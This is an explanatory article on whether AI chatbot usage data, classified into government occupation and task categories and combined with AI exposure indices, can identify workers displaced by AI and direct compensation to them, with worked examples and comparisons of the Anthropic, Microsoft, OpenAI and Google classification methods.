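# Attributing AI use to human occupations: can it measure displacement or direct compensation?

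## What has to be known before AI usage can tell us who lost work?

Attributing AI use to occupations means classifying conversations with an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude by the kind of paid work they resemble. AI companies and academic economists now do this with samples of up to a million conversations, using lists of jobs and tasks that the US government built for other purposes. The totals describe how much of a service's traffic looks like programming or office administration, for example. It is much harder to determine whether they could also be used to identify people who lost work to AI and direct compensation to them.

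Suppose a paralegal at a law firm pastes a supply contract into a chatbot and asks it to tidy the wording. For a payment to follow from that exchange, someone has to make four inferences:

1. From the conversation to a task: the request is a case of editing a legal document.
2. From the task to an occupation: editing this kind of document is paralegals' work, rather than the work of lawyers, legal secretaries or the firm's client.
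3. From the occupation's usage to lost work: because many such conversations took place, there is less paid work for paralegals than there would otherwise have been.
4. From lost work to a person: a particular paralegal bore the loss and should get the money.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. The person typing in this example still has a job. If AI took work from anyone here, it was most likely someone who does not appear in the conversation, perhaps a temp the firm did not call in or a junior it did not hire.

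The problem has become practical because AI usage figures are now published regularly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has released five waves of them, dated from December 2024 to February 2026 (Yin and Ogut, 2026, *Who Uses AI?*). Lawmakers have also introduced bills that would tax AI and help the workers it displaces, so the usage figures may seem like an easy way to decide where the money goes.

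### How the government divides up work

The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is the list of occupation codes that US federal agencies use to count workers and wages. Every worker falls into one of 867 detailed occupations, which the official summary, *Standard Occupational Classification*, arranges into broader groups. O\*NET, a Labor Department database of what people in each occupation do, splits some SOC occupations more finely and has data on 923 of the resulting titles.

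| Level | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SOC major group | 23 | Legal occupations |
| SOC minor group | 98 | Legal support workers |
| SOC broad occupation | 459 | Paralegals and legal assistants |
| SOC detailed occupation | 867 | Paralegals and legal assistants |
| O\*NET occupation title | 1,016 | Paralegals and legal assistants |
| O\*NET task | 18,838 | File pleadings with court clerks |
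| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | Research relevant legal materials to aid decision making |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | Edit written materials or documents |
| Generalized work activity | 41 | Getting information |

In O\*NET, a task is a sentence describing one occupation's work, and each occupation with data has about twenty. The task that fits the contract is listed under *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. It covers preparing, editing or reviewing legal documents, and includes contracts among its examples. O\*NET's *Task Statements* separates core tasks, which score at least 67% on relevance and 3.0 on average importance, from supplemental tasks, which fall short on either count. Even a perfect match to an occupation's task list may therefore be to a task that many people in the job rarely do.

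Different occupations share work activities. Each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity to exactly one generalized one. The links between tasks and detailed activities are less orderly. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* (detailed work activities) lists 24,087 of these links, an average of eleven or twelve tasks per detailed activity.

O\*NET ties each task to exactly one occupation, so classifying a conversation under a task also assigns it to an occupation, whether or not the text supports that choice. Classifying it under an activity avoids this, but the usage must later be divided among all the occupations that share the activity. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic reports O\*NET tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI match conversations to intermediate activities.

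Neither route solves the problem that a task statement combines an activity with its purpose, while the text of a chat often shows only the activity. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are assigned to this task, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Most other people who edit do so as part of another task, such as writing up research or drafting legal documents. A request to tidy a contract could easily be classified as editing, and would then be attributed to whichever occupations O\*NET links with editing.

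A chat about a legal document might come from a lawyer, a legal secretary, or a café owner who has just received a lease. O\*NET's *Legal Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* lists preparing legal papers, such as motions and subpoenas, as part of the job. If the café owner would otherwise have paid a law firm to review the lease, classifying the chat as legal work is arguably right for studying lost jobs, even though the user is not a legal worker. A chat log alone doesn't show the user's occupation or which worker the user might have hired.

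### Exposure, adoption, usage share and displacement

Four quantities tend to run together in discussion of AI and jobs. Customer service representatives are a good occupation for pulling them apart.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Customer service scores high. Bick and colleagues worked out how a widely used exposure score relates to actual use across all occupations, then used that relationship to predict use in each one. They predicted that 61% of customer service representatives use generative AI at work.

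Adoption is the share of workers in an occupation, or doing a task, who use AI for it. Measuring it takes a survey, because the count must include people who do not use AI. Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Respondents gave their occupation, saw the ten activities that O\*NET rates most important for it, ticked the ones they perform, and then ticked the ones that AI regularly helps with. Among customer service representatives, 30.1% used AI for their jobs, about half the predicted figure. The researchers suggest that standardised workflows and limits on the use of confidential data may reduce AI use among clerical workers. They also consider their figures a lower bound, since people may not notice AI built into other software.

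Usage share is the share of an AI service's conversations that a classifier assigns to a task or occupation. "Respond to customer problems or inquiries" accounts for at least 7% of use in the Microsoft Copilot data that Bick and colleagues examined, whereas no activity exceeds 4.1% of AI-assisted work in their own survey. Customer service representatives probably did not produce all of that Copilot use, since fewer than a third of them use AI at all. The conversations come from a free consumer chatbot, as Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Working with AI*, and some were probably from customers seeking help with their own problems.

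Displacement is a loss of jobs, hours or hiring that would not have occurred without AI, and none of the other three quantities determines its size. Suppose a retailer replaces all its phone representatives with an automated agent. They lose their jobs even though adoption among them was zero, and the agent runs on the retailer's own systems, so its work does not appear in consumer chat data. At a competitor, every representative uses AI to draft replies, and the same number of staff answer more queries. Adoption is then total without any displacement, at least within that firm.

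The gap between usage share and adoption has a simple algebraic form. Bick and colleagues write the number of conversations about a task *t* as

C<sub>t</sub> = ω<sub>t</sub> × a<sub>t</sub> × n<sub>t</sub>

where ω<sub>t</sub> is the task's share of all work in the economy, a<sub>t</sub> is the adoption rate among people who do it, and n<sub>t</sub> is the number of chats it takes to help with one instance. Dividing by the total number of conversations gives the usage share. Take a common task that makes up 4% of all work, with 10% adoption and one chat per instance, and a rare task that makes up 0.5% of work, with 40% adoption and two chats per instance. The products are equal (0.4 in both cases), so the two tasks have identical usage shares although adoption differs fourfold.

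Legal work shows something like this in real data. The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* compares each occupation's US Claude usage in August 2025 with the size of its workforce. Usage was 0.7 times what workforce size would predict for lawyers and 12 times for writers. Yet in the survey by Bick and colleagues, 50.1% of workers who research laws and precedents use AI for it, one of the higher rates for any activity. Both figures can be right, because lawyers are not the only people who do legal research. Lawyers may also use AI more than the Claude data suggest, if they prefer other products or need fewer chats.

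### Resemblance and cause

Usage attribution assigns an AI interaction to the task and occupation whose work it resembles. Causal attribution is the judgment that AI caused a particular loss of work. Classifying the contract as "legal editing" and then assigning it to "paralegals" is usage attribution. This can be hard in practice, but it can be checked by asking the person what they do for a living and what the document was for. Causal attribution can't be checked this way because it depends on what would have happened without AI.

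O\*NET lists 376,200 paralegals in 2024, and an earlier edition lists 366,200 for 2023. This rise of 10,000 does not rule out displacement, since without AI the rise might have been 20,000. A fall would not have proved displacement either. Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that when an occupation highly exposed to AI shrinks, the cause may be something else, such as work-from-home policies, which are common in the same occupations. He adds that surveys of workers are poorly suited to finding out why layoffs happened, and that employers' own accounts are likely to get less reliable over time, as firms make other investments around AI and can no longer tell which change had which effect.

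Heavy AI use in an occupation is some evidence about demand for its workers, but it is unclear whether it points to a rise or a fall. If chatbots do much of the work paralegals bill for, demand for paralegals might fall. But editing documents is one of fourteen tasks on the O\*NET list, alongside filing pleadings and meeting clients. Bick and colleagues, following earlier research on technology and jobs, expect work that a technology performs to lose value while the work around it gains value, so AI editing could make the rest of a paralegal's job worth more. Usage data also loses track of displaced workers, because someone who loses a job stops having work conversations. Yin and Ogut accordingly conclude that usage logs capture how AI assists its active users more directly than how it replaces workers.

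### How much error each use can bear

Occupational usage data can still show national trends when many conversations are misclassified. If a classifier puts a tenth of all legal editing under "general editing" every month, the legal total will be too low, but its rise or fall will still be visible. Some aggregate estimates are even less sensitive to misclassification. Bick and colleagues show that, if every task took the same number of chats, the economy-wide productivity gain from AI would equal the overall adoption rate multiplied by the average gain per task, weighted by usage share. Moving a conversation from one task to another would then change the estimate only to the extent that AI helps with the two tasks by different amounts. Trends are less reliable when the errors change over time. Anthropic launched its programming tool Claude Code in March 2025 and changed its prices at least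 twice while the public data were accumulating, and Yin and Ogut think it plausible that such changes altered who was using the service.

Payments are different because a mistake in one person's favour does not make up for a mistake against another. Errors also compound across the four inferences that link a conversation to a payment. If each inference were right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, all four would be right about 66% of the time. Nine in ten is a generous guess for the causal inference, for which nobody has an error rate.

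Yin and Ogut estimated the cost of one of these errors using a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund. They ranked occupations by exposure twice, first with the published usage data and then with the data reweighted to match the actual workforce. Under the first ranking, 39% of the money ($3.9 billion) would go to occupations that the second did not identify as exposed. The exercise covers only the choice of occupations, and a fund that chose them correctly would still have to decide which people in them to help.

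An occupation code helps little with that last choice. Bick and colleagues found that detailed occupation accounts for less than 20% of the variation in whether an individual worker uses AI. The activity being done explains about 11% of the variation in use, and adding the worker's identity raises that to 44%. Age, sex, race and education contribute very little. Two paralegals can have the same code and task list, yet one may use AI all day while the other never uses it. If the firm cuts one of them, the code doesn't help determine whether AI was the reason.

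## How do exposure indices score occupations?

An exposure index gives each occupation one score, which its makers set by comparing descriptions of the work with an account of what AI can do. They don't need conversation logs or a survey, so the index covers even jobs whose workers never use a chatbot. This makes it the obvious starting point for a list of occupations to compensate. The most cited index dates from 2023, and economists were still using its scores in employment studies in 2026 (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026).

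### Three ways to build one

In 2019, Michael Webb built an index from AI patents. He used a program to extract verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the patents' titles and from O\*NET's task statements. A task scores high if its pairs are common in the patent titles. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review prepared for the centre that runs O\*NET, describes this method and the two below.

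Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) scored occupations by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks. They took ten AI applications, such as language modelling and image recognition, and asked crowd workers whether each one was related to each of 52 human abilities that O\*NET tracks. An ability's exposure score is the sum of its links to the ten applications. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much the job draws on each. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the researchers then rescaled the scores for 774 occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 therefore places an occupation one standard deviation above the average, but doesn't correspond to any share of the job.

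Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, in a team led from OpenAI, asked a more concrete question in *GPTs are GPTs*, first released in 2023: would access to a large language model cut the time a task takes by at least half, without loss of quality? Human raters answered it for detailed work activities and some tasks, and GPT-4 answered it for all 19,265 task statements. Each answer falls into one of four classes:

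- E0: no, AI would not halve the time.
- E1: yes, with a general-purpose AI system alone.
- E2: yes, but only with additional software built around the model.
- E3: yes, but only if the system can also work with images.

Halving the time is a demanding threshold, so a task that AI speeds up by 40% is scored E0, the same as digging a trench. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a lower threshold of a 25% time saving. It reports that nearly all UK jobs had some exposure by 2023/24, though only a minority were heavily affected.

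None of the three indices separates work that AI would take over from work that it would help people do. They are also old for this field. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Eloundou scores as measuring what was technically feasible in early 2023. Later researchers have rewritten the rubric for newer systems, changed the models that apply it, or replaced rating with direct tests.

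### From task scores to an occupation score

The task-based indices share one formula. Each task *i* in occupation *k* has a score β, and each task has a weight π, its share of the job, with the weights adding up to 1. The occupation's exposure is

ε<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>k,i</sub> × β<sub>k,i</sub>

In the Eloundou scheme, a task's score is 0 if it is labelled E0 and 1 if it is labelled E1. Tasks labelled E2 or E3, which would need extra software or vision to be sped up, get a value δ between 0 and 1. Eloundou and colleagues published three versions, which set δ to 0 (α), 0.5 (β) and 1 (ζ). Most later work uses β.

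Take an invented occupation, the permit coordinator at a building firm, with five tasks:

| Task | Share of time | Class | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft application letters | 25% | E1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Check applications against city records | 30% | E2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Compare scanned site drawings | 10% | E3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Meet inspectors on site | 20% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
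| Calm angry neighbours by phone | 15% | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Occupation score** | 100% | | **0.25** | **0.45** | **0.65** |

A programme that supported every occupation scoring above 0.5 would exclude permit coordinators at half credit and include them at full credit. They would qualify once δ exceeded 0.625, even though their work had not changed.

The weights also affect the score, though less here. If every task counted equally, the half-credit score would be 0.40 instead of 0.45. Eloundou and colleagues gave O\*NET's core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Mouchel and colleagues estimated time shares from O\*NET survey answers about how often workers do each task.

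Scores also depend on when the rubric was written. Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 version assumes a chatbot that can browse the public web and work in ordinary office software. If the city's records are on a public website, checking them is rated E1 under this version, and the coordinator's half-credit score rises from 0.45 to 0.60.

### How the choices change who counts

*Who Counts as Exposed?* measures how much such decisions matter across the whole economy. Seven open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET under two setups. In the first, the models saw only the task and the rubric. In the second, they also received up to five retrieved news or research passages, six O\*NET descriptors of the workplace, and instructions to split the task into steps and label it by whichever step takes up most of the time. For each setup, the team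 combined the seven ratings in two ways, using a plain average and an average with weights fitted to Claude usage.

Anthropic publishes a usage score for each task, and most of these scores are zero. The researchers fitted seven nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so that the weighted average rating comes as close as possible to the usage scores.

Weighting the seven models' ratings to fit usage data is a weak correction against reality. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks have any recorded usage, and the mean usage score is 0.067, while the models' average ratings run from 0.205 to 0.369. No weighted mixture of the ratings can average as low as 0.067, so the fit favors the model with the lowest ratings. That model, Qwen3, received 51% of the weight, and two models received none. A zero in the usage data may also mean only that people do the task with another product. The usage score also depends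 on the older index, because Anthropic's score is set to zero for any task that the 2023 ratings put below 0.5.

The new ratings differ from the old ones mainly in how many tasks they place in E2 and E3. GPT-4 placed 41.4% of tasks in these categories in 2023, while the new models, given the extra context, placed between 12% and 24%. Six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed (E1) than GPT-4 did. The number of exposed workers therefore depends on δ, as does which index gives the lower count. The table shows how many millions of US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

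| Credit for E2 and E3 (δ) | 2023 scores | New index, plain average | New index, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Mouchel and colleagues call δ, the weight given to E2 tasks, a normative choice that no data can settle. For compensation, there is a case for setting it at 0, since software that doesn't exist can't have displaced anyone. But E2 also covers tasks that need access to a firm's internal data or systems, and some firms have already built that access. A retailer that connects an automated agent to its order database is using AI for E2 tasks, and firms like this are where whole teams might lose their jobs. An index doesn't record which firms have built such access.

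The extra context matters about as much as the credit. With a plain average and δ at 0.5, adding the context cut the number of workers counted as exposed from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Some occupations score very differently on the fitted index than they did in 2023. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

The new index is better than the 2023 ratings at picking out tasks that people use Claude for. Among tasks that the 2023 ratings called feasible, those ratings rank a used task above an unused one 54% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The new versions do so 64 to 67% of the time. Yet the fitted index puts 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude usage in E0. This isn't always an error, since people may use AI for a task without halving its time. Nobody outside the project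 has checked the labels, and the raters are fairly small models judging what much larger ones can do.

### Changing the rater

The 2023 scores that economists reuse came from a single model, GPT-4. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that these models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, agreed on only 57 to 73% of task labels, and that mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. One model put 3% of occupations in the high-risk group and another put 51% there.

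The choice of rater affects estimates of job loss. Yin and colleagues ran the same county-level employment analysis with each model's scores. Depending on the model, the estimated effect of exposure ranged from negative and statistically significant to positive and insignificant. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes this as losses under one model and gains under another. "No detectable effect" is a safer reading of the insignificant positive estimate, but the difference is still enough to reverse a policy conclusion. She advises researchers to publish the range across models, and policymakers not to base retraining priorities on one model's estimate.

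*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* offers more reassuring evidence. It builds an index around reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and compares three newer raters, whose task scores correlate at 0.87 to 0.90. This agreement could be due to a clearer rubric, or to recent models resembling one another more than those of 2025 did. Even so, one rater's occupation average was 33.1 while the other two averaged about 29, a difference large enough to move occupations near a cut-off to the other side of it.

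Agreement doesn't make the ratings right either. Yin and colleagues object that using models as raters is circular, because the technology being studied is also doing the measuring. Putka and colleagues argue for keeping models as raters because of the problems with human ones. A paralegal knows the job but perhaps not what current AI can do, an AI researcher has the opposite gap, and averaging their answers won't fill in what neither of them knows. People are also too expensive to re-rate more than 800 occupations regularly. I think both objections hold, because averaging the ratings of seven models won't remove a blind spot they all share.

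One alternative is to have AI do the tasks and ask people who know the work to grade the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, did this for 6,648 O\*NET tasks, using 41 language models and more than 60,000 gradings by workers with relevant experience. The graders judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. For tasks that take about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025, and models have improved further since.

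Occupations rank differently by success rate than by rating. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, 49.8%, but it is one of only two major groups to score higher than in 2023 in Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index. Both results can hold, because a draft contract that needs corrections fails the "no edits" test but may still halve a paralegal's time. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, 69.0%, but only because the study left out purely physical tasks. That rate covers the text work in a repair job, which may be a small part of the job. GPT-4 also chose which tasks were suitable for testing, so the sample still depends on a model's judgment.

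### Exposure against surveyed use

Bick and colleagues compared six exposure scores with the adoption rates from their survey of workers. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each score accounts for.

| Index | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | – |
| Eloundou ζ (full credit) | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou β (half credit) | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | – |
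| Eloundou α (no credit) | 5% | 7% |

The sixth, a 2018 index of suitability for machine learning, accounts for less than 1% across occupations.

The best predictor of generative AI use is an index from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This is probably because the Felten and Eloundou scores largely capture how cognitive a job is, while Webb's do not (Rai, 2026, *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*). An index that only separated desk jobs from manual ones would predict adoption fairly well, since desk workers use AI more. An index's ability to predict adoption is therefore useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence that the index measures anything specific to AI.

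The poor result for α may be due more to GPT-4's 2023 labels than to the idea of counting only direct exposure. In Mouchel and colleagues' comparison with Claude usage, the 2023 scores also do worst at δ = 0, with a correlation of 0.51, while the new scores reach 0.68 to 0.69.

Why would exposure and use come apart? Bick and colleagues model the decision this way. Worker *i* uses AI for task *t* if the productivity gain exceeds the cost of adopting it:

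g<sub>t</sub> > μ<sub>t</sub> + ξ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i,t</sub>

Here μ is a barrier that comes with the task, such as confidential data, ξ is the worker's own reluctance or lack of skill, and ε is whatever remains. An exposure score estimates only g, so it overstates use where the barriers are high, most clearly in clerical work. The scores predict that 54.0% of receptionists use AI at work, but in the survey only 7.6% do. The predicted and surveyed rates are 61.0% and 16.8% for medical secretaries, and 51.8% and 18.1% for bank tellers.

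The predictions are instead too low for special education teachers (38.6% predicted, 70.9% actual) and construction equipment operators (19.5% and 60.7%). I would not rely on the last figure, since the occupation charts include groups with as few as twenty respondents.

An exposure index can be wrong about AI adoption in clerical work and still be right about the risk to clerical jobs, because low use doesn't show that those workers are safe. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that existing exposure measures cover whether automation is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast it happens. The review also concludes that it is still unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

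### The indices proposed for O\*NET

The US government may soon publish its own scores. Putka and colleagues reviewed 19 studies, 16 of which used O\*NET data, and in June 2026 proposed 16 indices for O\*NET to consider. Four cover whether AI can show the level of knowledge or skill a job requires, and which of the job's software and advertised skills relate to AI. The other twelve form six pairs, which cover tasks, whole occupations and job advertisements. Each pair has one index for automation, where AI acts without human approval, and one for augmentation, where AI assists and a person stays responsible.

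Some of the indices would have models rate an occupation as a whole, because the formula above, a sum over tasks, misses how the tasks depend on one another. For example, our permit coordinator may need to have met the inspector to know what to write in the letter. Other indices would rate what psychologists call contextual performance, such as helping colleagues or mentoring new staff. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this less than it affects tasks, so task-only indices may overstate how much AI can affect a job. However, O\*NET has no lists of such behaviour by occupation, and the plan is for language models to write them, so models would be rating AI against job descriptions that models had partly invented.

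Several models would each produce every rating several times, and the spread would measure uncertainty. The proposal also includes regular updates and keeping old scores, so that users can follow changes over time. This would address the habit of reusing 2023 numbers. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine 16 indices into a decision about an occupation.

### Ranking groups and finding people

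Indices agree most when they compare broad occupational groups. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* all three raters put computer and mathematical occupations first, office and administrative support second and construction last. Across all 923 occupations, the rank correlation between Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index and the 2023 scores is 0.91 at half credit, but 0.54 if only direct exposure counts. Northwestern University's account of Yin and colleagues' work describes the models' occupational rankings as barely correlated. A statement like "office work is more exposed than construction" therefore seems safe, but one like "accountants are more exposed than paralegals" does not.

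A payment rule needs a cutoff as well as a ranking. Under the 2023 scores, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 0.5% under the index fitted to Claude usage. For the best-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. Claude's users are mostly knowledge workers, and fitting an index to their usage would direct support towards higher earners. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the version without usage data for describing what AI can do.

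An index also cannot distinguish between workers in the same occupation. Bick and colleagues estimate that the better indices explain only 8 to 9% of the variation in whether an individual worker uses AI, slightly less than half of what occupation itself explains.

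## How does a conversation get an occupation code?

Exposure indices start from job descriptions, but companies that run chatbots can start from what people type and match it to a job. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all publish usage figures in O\*NET's categories, and each uses a language model to read the text and pick the category. The companies' methods differ in what the model labels and in when, if ever, an occupation is assigned.

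### Choosing one task out of 19,530

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper in the Anthropic Economic Index series. The method relies on Clio, a system in which Claude answers fixed questions about each conversation and analysts see only grouped results. The main sample was one million Claude.ai conversations from Free and Pro accounts, dated 16 to 23 December 2024, and excluded business customers.

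Each conversation goes through these steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, answers yes or no to one question: does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task? A "no" removes it.
2. Claude picks the best match from 12 very broad tasks, such as "Conduct scientific research and technical analysis across disciplines".
3. Claude picks again from the narrower tasks under that heading. The whole tree has 474 of these.
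4. Claude picks one O\*NET task from those under the narrower heading.
5. Clio counts the conversations for each task and drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

The researchers needed a tree because nearly 20,000 task statements would not fit into one prompt. To build it, they turned each statement into 768 numbers that represent its meaning and grouped similar statements into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude then wrote broader headings for each neighbourhood and filed every statement under the best one. The tree therefore groups tasks by their wording rather than by occupation. Claude chooses from about 40 options at a typical step, but it can't correct a wrong choice near the top at a lower level.

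The classification prompt requires one answer, the task that best matches what the assistant does. A request such as tidying the paralegal's contract could count as either legal or general editing, and the published totals don't show that the choice was close. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar overall results, which is reassuring about broad shares but doesn't settle how to classify the contract.

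The screening question is loose, and 23% of the conversations that passed it were not work. Most of these still matched an occupational task, so someone planning their own meals, for example, adds to the count for dietitians.

The last step turns tasks into occupations. O\*NET files each task entry under one occupation, but the same sentence can appear under several, and Handa and colleagues treat it as a single shared task. They divide its conversations equally:

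U<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> C<sub>t</sub> / m<sub>t</sub>

Here C<sub>t</sub> is the number of conversations matched to task *t*, m<sub>t</sub> is the number of occupations that share the task, and the sum runs over all the tasks of occupation *k*. If 900 conversations match a task that three occupations share, each occupation gets 300, even if one employs a hundred times as many people as the others. A major group's usage share is the sum of its occupations' counts divided by the total. Computer and mathematical occupations had a share of 37.2%.

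### The user's goal and the AI's action

One conversation can resemble work from two different jobs. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of someone asking Microsoft's Copilot how to print a document. The user's goal is to operate office equipment, which is the user's own work. The AI's action is to train someone to use that equipment, which a colleague or a support desk might otherwise have done.

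The Microsoft researchers coded the user's side and the AI's side separately in about 200,000 US conversations from January to September 2024. Half were a uniform sample of all use, which supplies most of the results, and half were conversations the user had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In 40% of conversations, the two sides had no activities in common. For displacement, the AI's side is more interesting because it points to the third party whose help the user didn't need. Anthropic's prompt asks only about the assistant's task, so its single label also describes the AI's side.

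GPT-4o first summarises the user's goal and the AI's action in the style of an O\*NET activity, with several wordings of each. The pipeline then sorts the 332 intermediate activities by their similarity to these summaries, and GPT-4o decides whether each activity matches. A conversation can match no activities or several, and it is divided equally among those it matches. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the workplace version of Copilot, reports an average of 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side and 3.26 on the AI's.

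The researchers matched conversations to activities rather than tasks so they would not have to guess the user's occupation. More than thirty occupations, including data scientists and web developers, have their own programming tasks, but a single intermediate activity covers programming. A match to an activity applies to every occupation that includes it. "Analyze market or industry conditions", for instance, is part of 29 occupations.

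As a result, Microsoft's method never gives a conversation an occupation code. It gives each occupation an "AI applicability score" instead:

a<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>kj</sub> × 1[f<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0.05%] × c<sub>j</sub> × s<sub>j</sub>

The weight w is activity *j*'s share of occupation *k*'s work, based on O\*NET's importance and relevance ratings. The bracket equals 1 if the activity accounts for at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The term c is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, and s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The researchers compute the score for each side and average the two.

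Suppose a job is 60% editing and 40% delivering court papers. Editing makes up 3% of Copilot use, the AI completes 80% of such requests, and in half of them it can handle at least a moderate part of the work. Delivering papers falls below the usage threshold, so it adds nothing to the score, which is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If people used Copilot for editing twice as often, the score would still be 0.24, because use beyond the threshold doesn't change it.

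Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05% threshold because it left the fewest occupations with none or all of their activities covered. They warn that absolute figures depend heavily on this choice and recommend using the scores only to compare occupations. Even some comparisons are surprising. Legal support workers, the group that includes paralegals, score 0.06, close to the bottom, while media and communication workers score 0.38. Yet paralegals are highly exposed in the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude usage. One possible reason is that specialised legal activities were too rare in conversations with a free consumer chatbot to pass the threshold.

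### Coding a message or a cluster

OpenAI reports ChatGPT use as shares of messages, not conversations, and sorts them into the same intermediate activities that Microsoft uses. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which compares task ratings for different countries, uses a public OpenAI series that runs from July 2024 to June 2026 and has one version for all messages and another for work-related ones. The comparison covers 164 named activities, about half of the 332. The Atlas's task ratings correlate much more strongly with the work-related version, so the filter that decides what counts as work has a large effect on the result. As with Microsoft's figures, linking these activities to occupations takes a further step.

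Google labels groups of conversations. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, which covers 14.7 million interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. These came from the Gemini app, Google Search's AI Mode, and the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model.

A Gemini model first removes conversations that aren't part of paid work, including job hunting and study. It then summarises each remaining conversation, covering the professional task and any specialised knowledge or tools. The pipeline discards the full text. A clustering program groups similar summaries, and Gemini writes a label for each cluster. Across work and non-work use, this produced 550,407 clusters, averaging about 27 interactions each.

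Gemini then assigns each cluster to one of 34 occupational groups, then to an occupation within that group, and then to one of that occupation's tasks. Google's researchers created the groups themselves, after tests showed that working down the official SOC levels added errors at each level. Anthropic's method goes the other way, from task to occupation. If a paralegal and a property manager each tidy a contract, their conversations might well land in the same cluster, and Gemini would then have to pick one occupation for both.

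Google deletes clusters with fewer than ten users and counts a task as in use only if at least 25 people did it. The minimum for an occupation is 50 people. Under these rules, 68% of detailed occupations and about 20% of tasks showed use. Anthropic's thresholds are lower, so the two companies' counts of "tasks in use" are not comparable.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and found the assigned task acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the broadest level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the level of O\*NET tasks. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, because the privacy policy lets staff read those. The researchers acknowledge that these conversations probably differ from ordinary use. With only 150 cases, sampling error alone is five or six points either way.

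"Acceptable" is also a generous standard, as Google's tests show. In one test, three in-house raters reviewed 120 work clusters and judged whether each assigned label was right or close enough not to distort its economic meaning. In another, Gemini wrote 16,050 artificial work conversations, each for a known task, and the researchers counted how often the pipeline recovered the original label.

| Level | Raters called the label reasonable | Pipeline recovered the known label |
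|---|---|---|
| SOC major group | 96.1% | 71.6% |
| Occupation title | 92.8% | 42.5% |
| O\*NET task | 85.8% | 22.6% |

At the task level, Google's approval rate is almost the same as Anthropic's 86%. But when Google's pipeline was tested on artificial conversations, each written for a known task, it found that task less than a quarter of the time. This test may understate accuracy, because a conversation written for one task can fit another equally well, or overstate it, if Gemini classifies its own phrasing more easily. Iscenko and colleagues treat the approval rates and the test results as rough bounds and rely mostly on broad categories.

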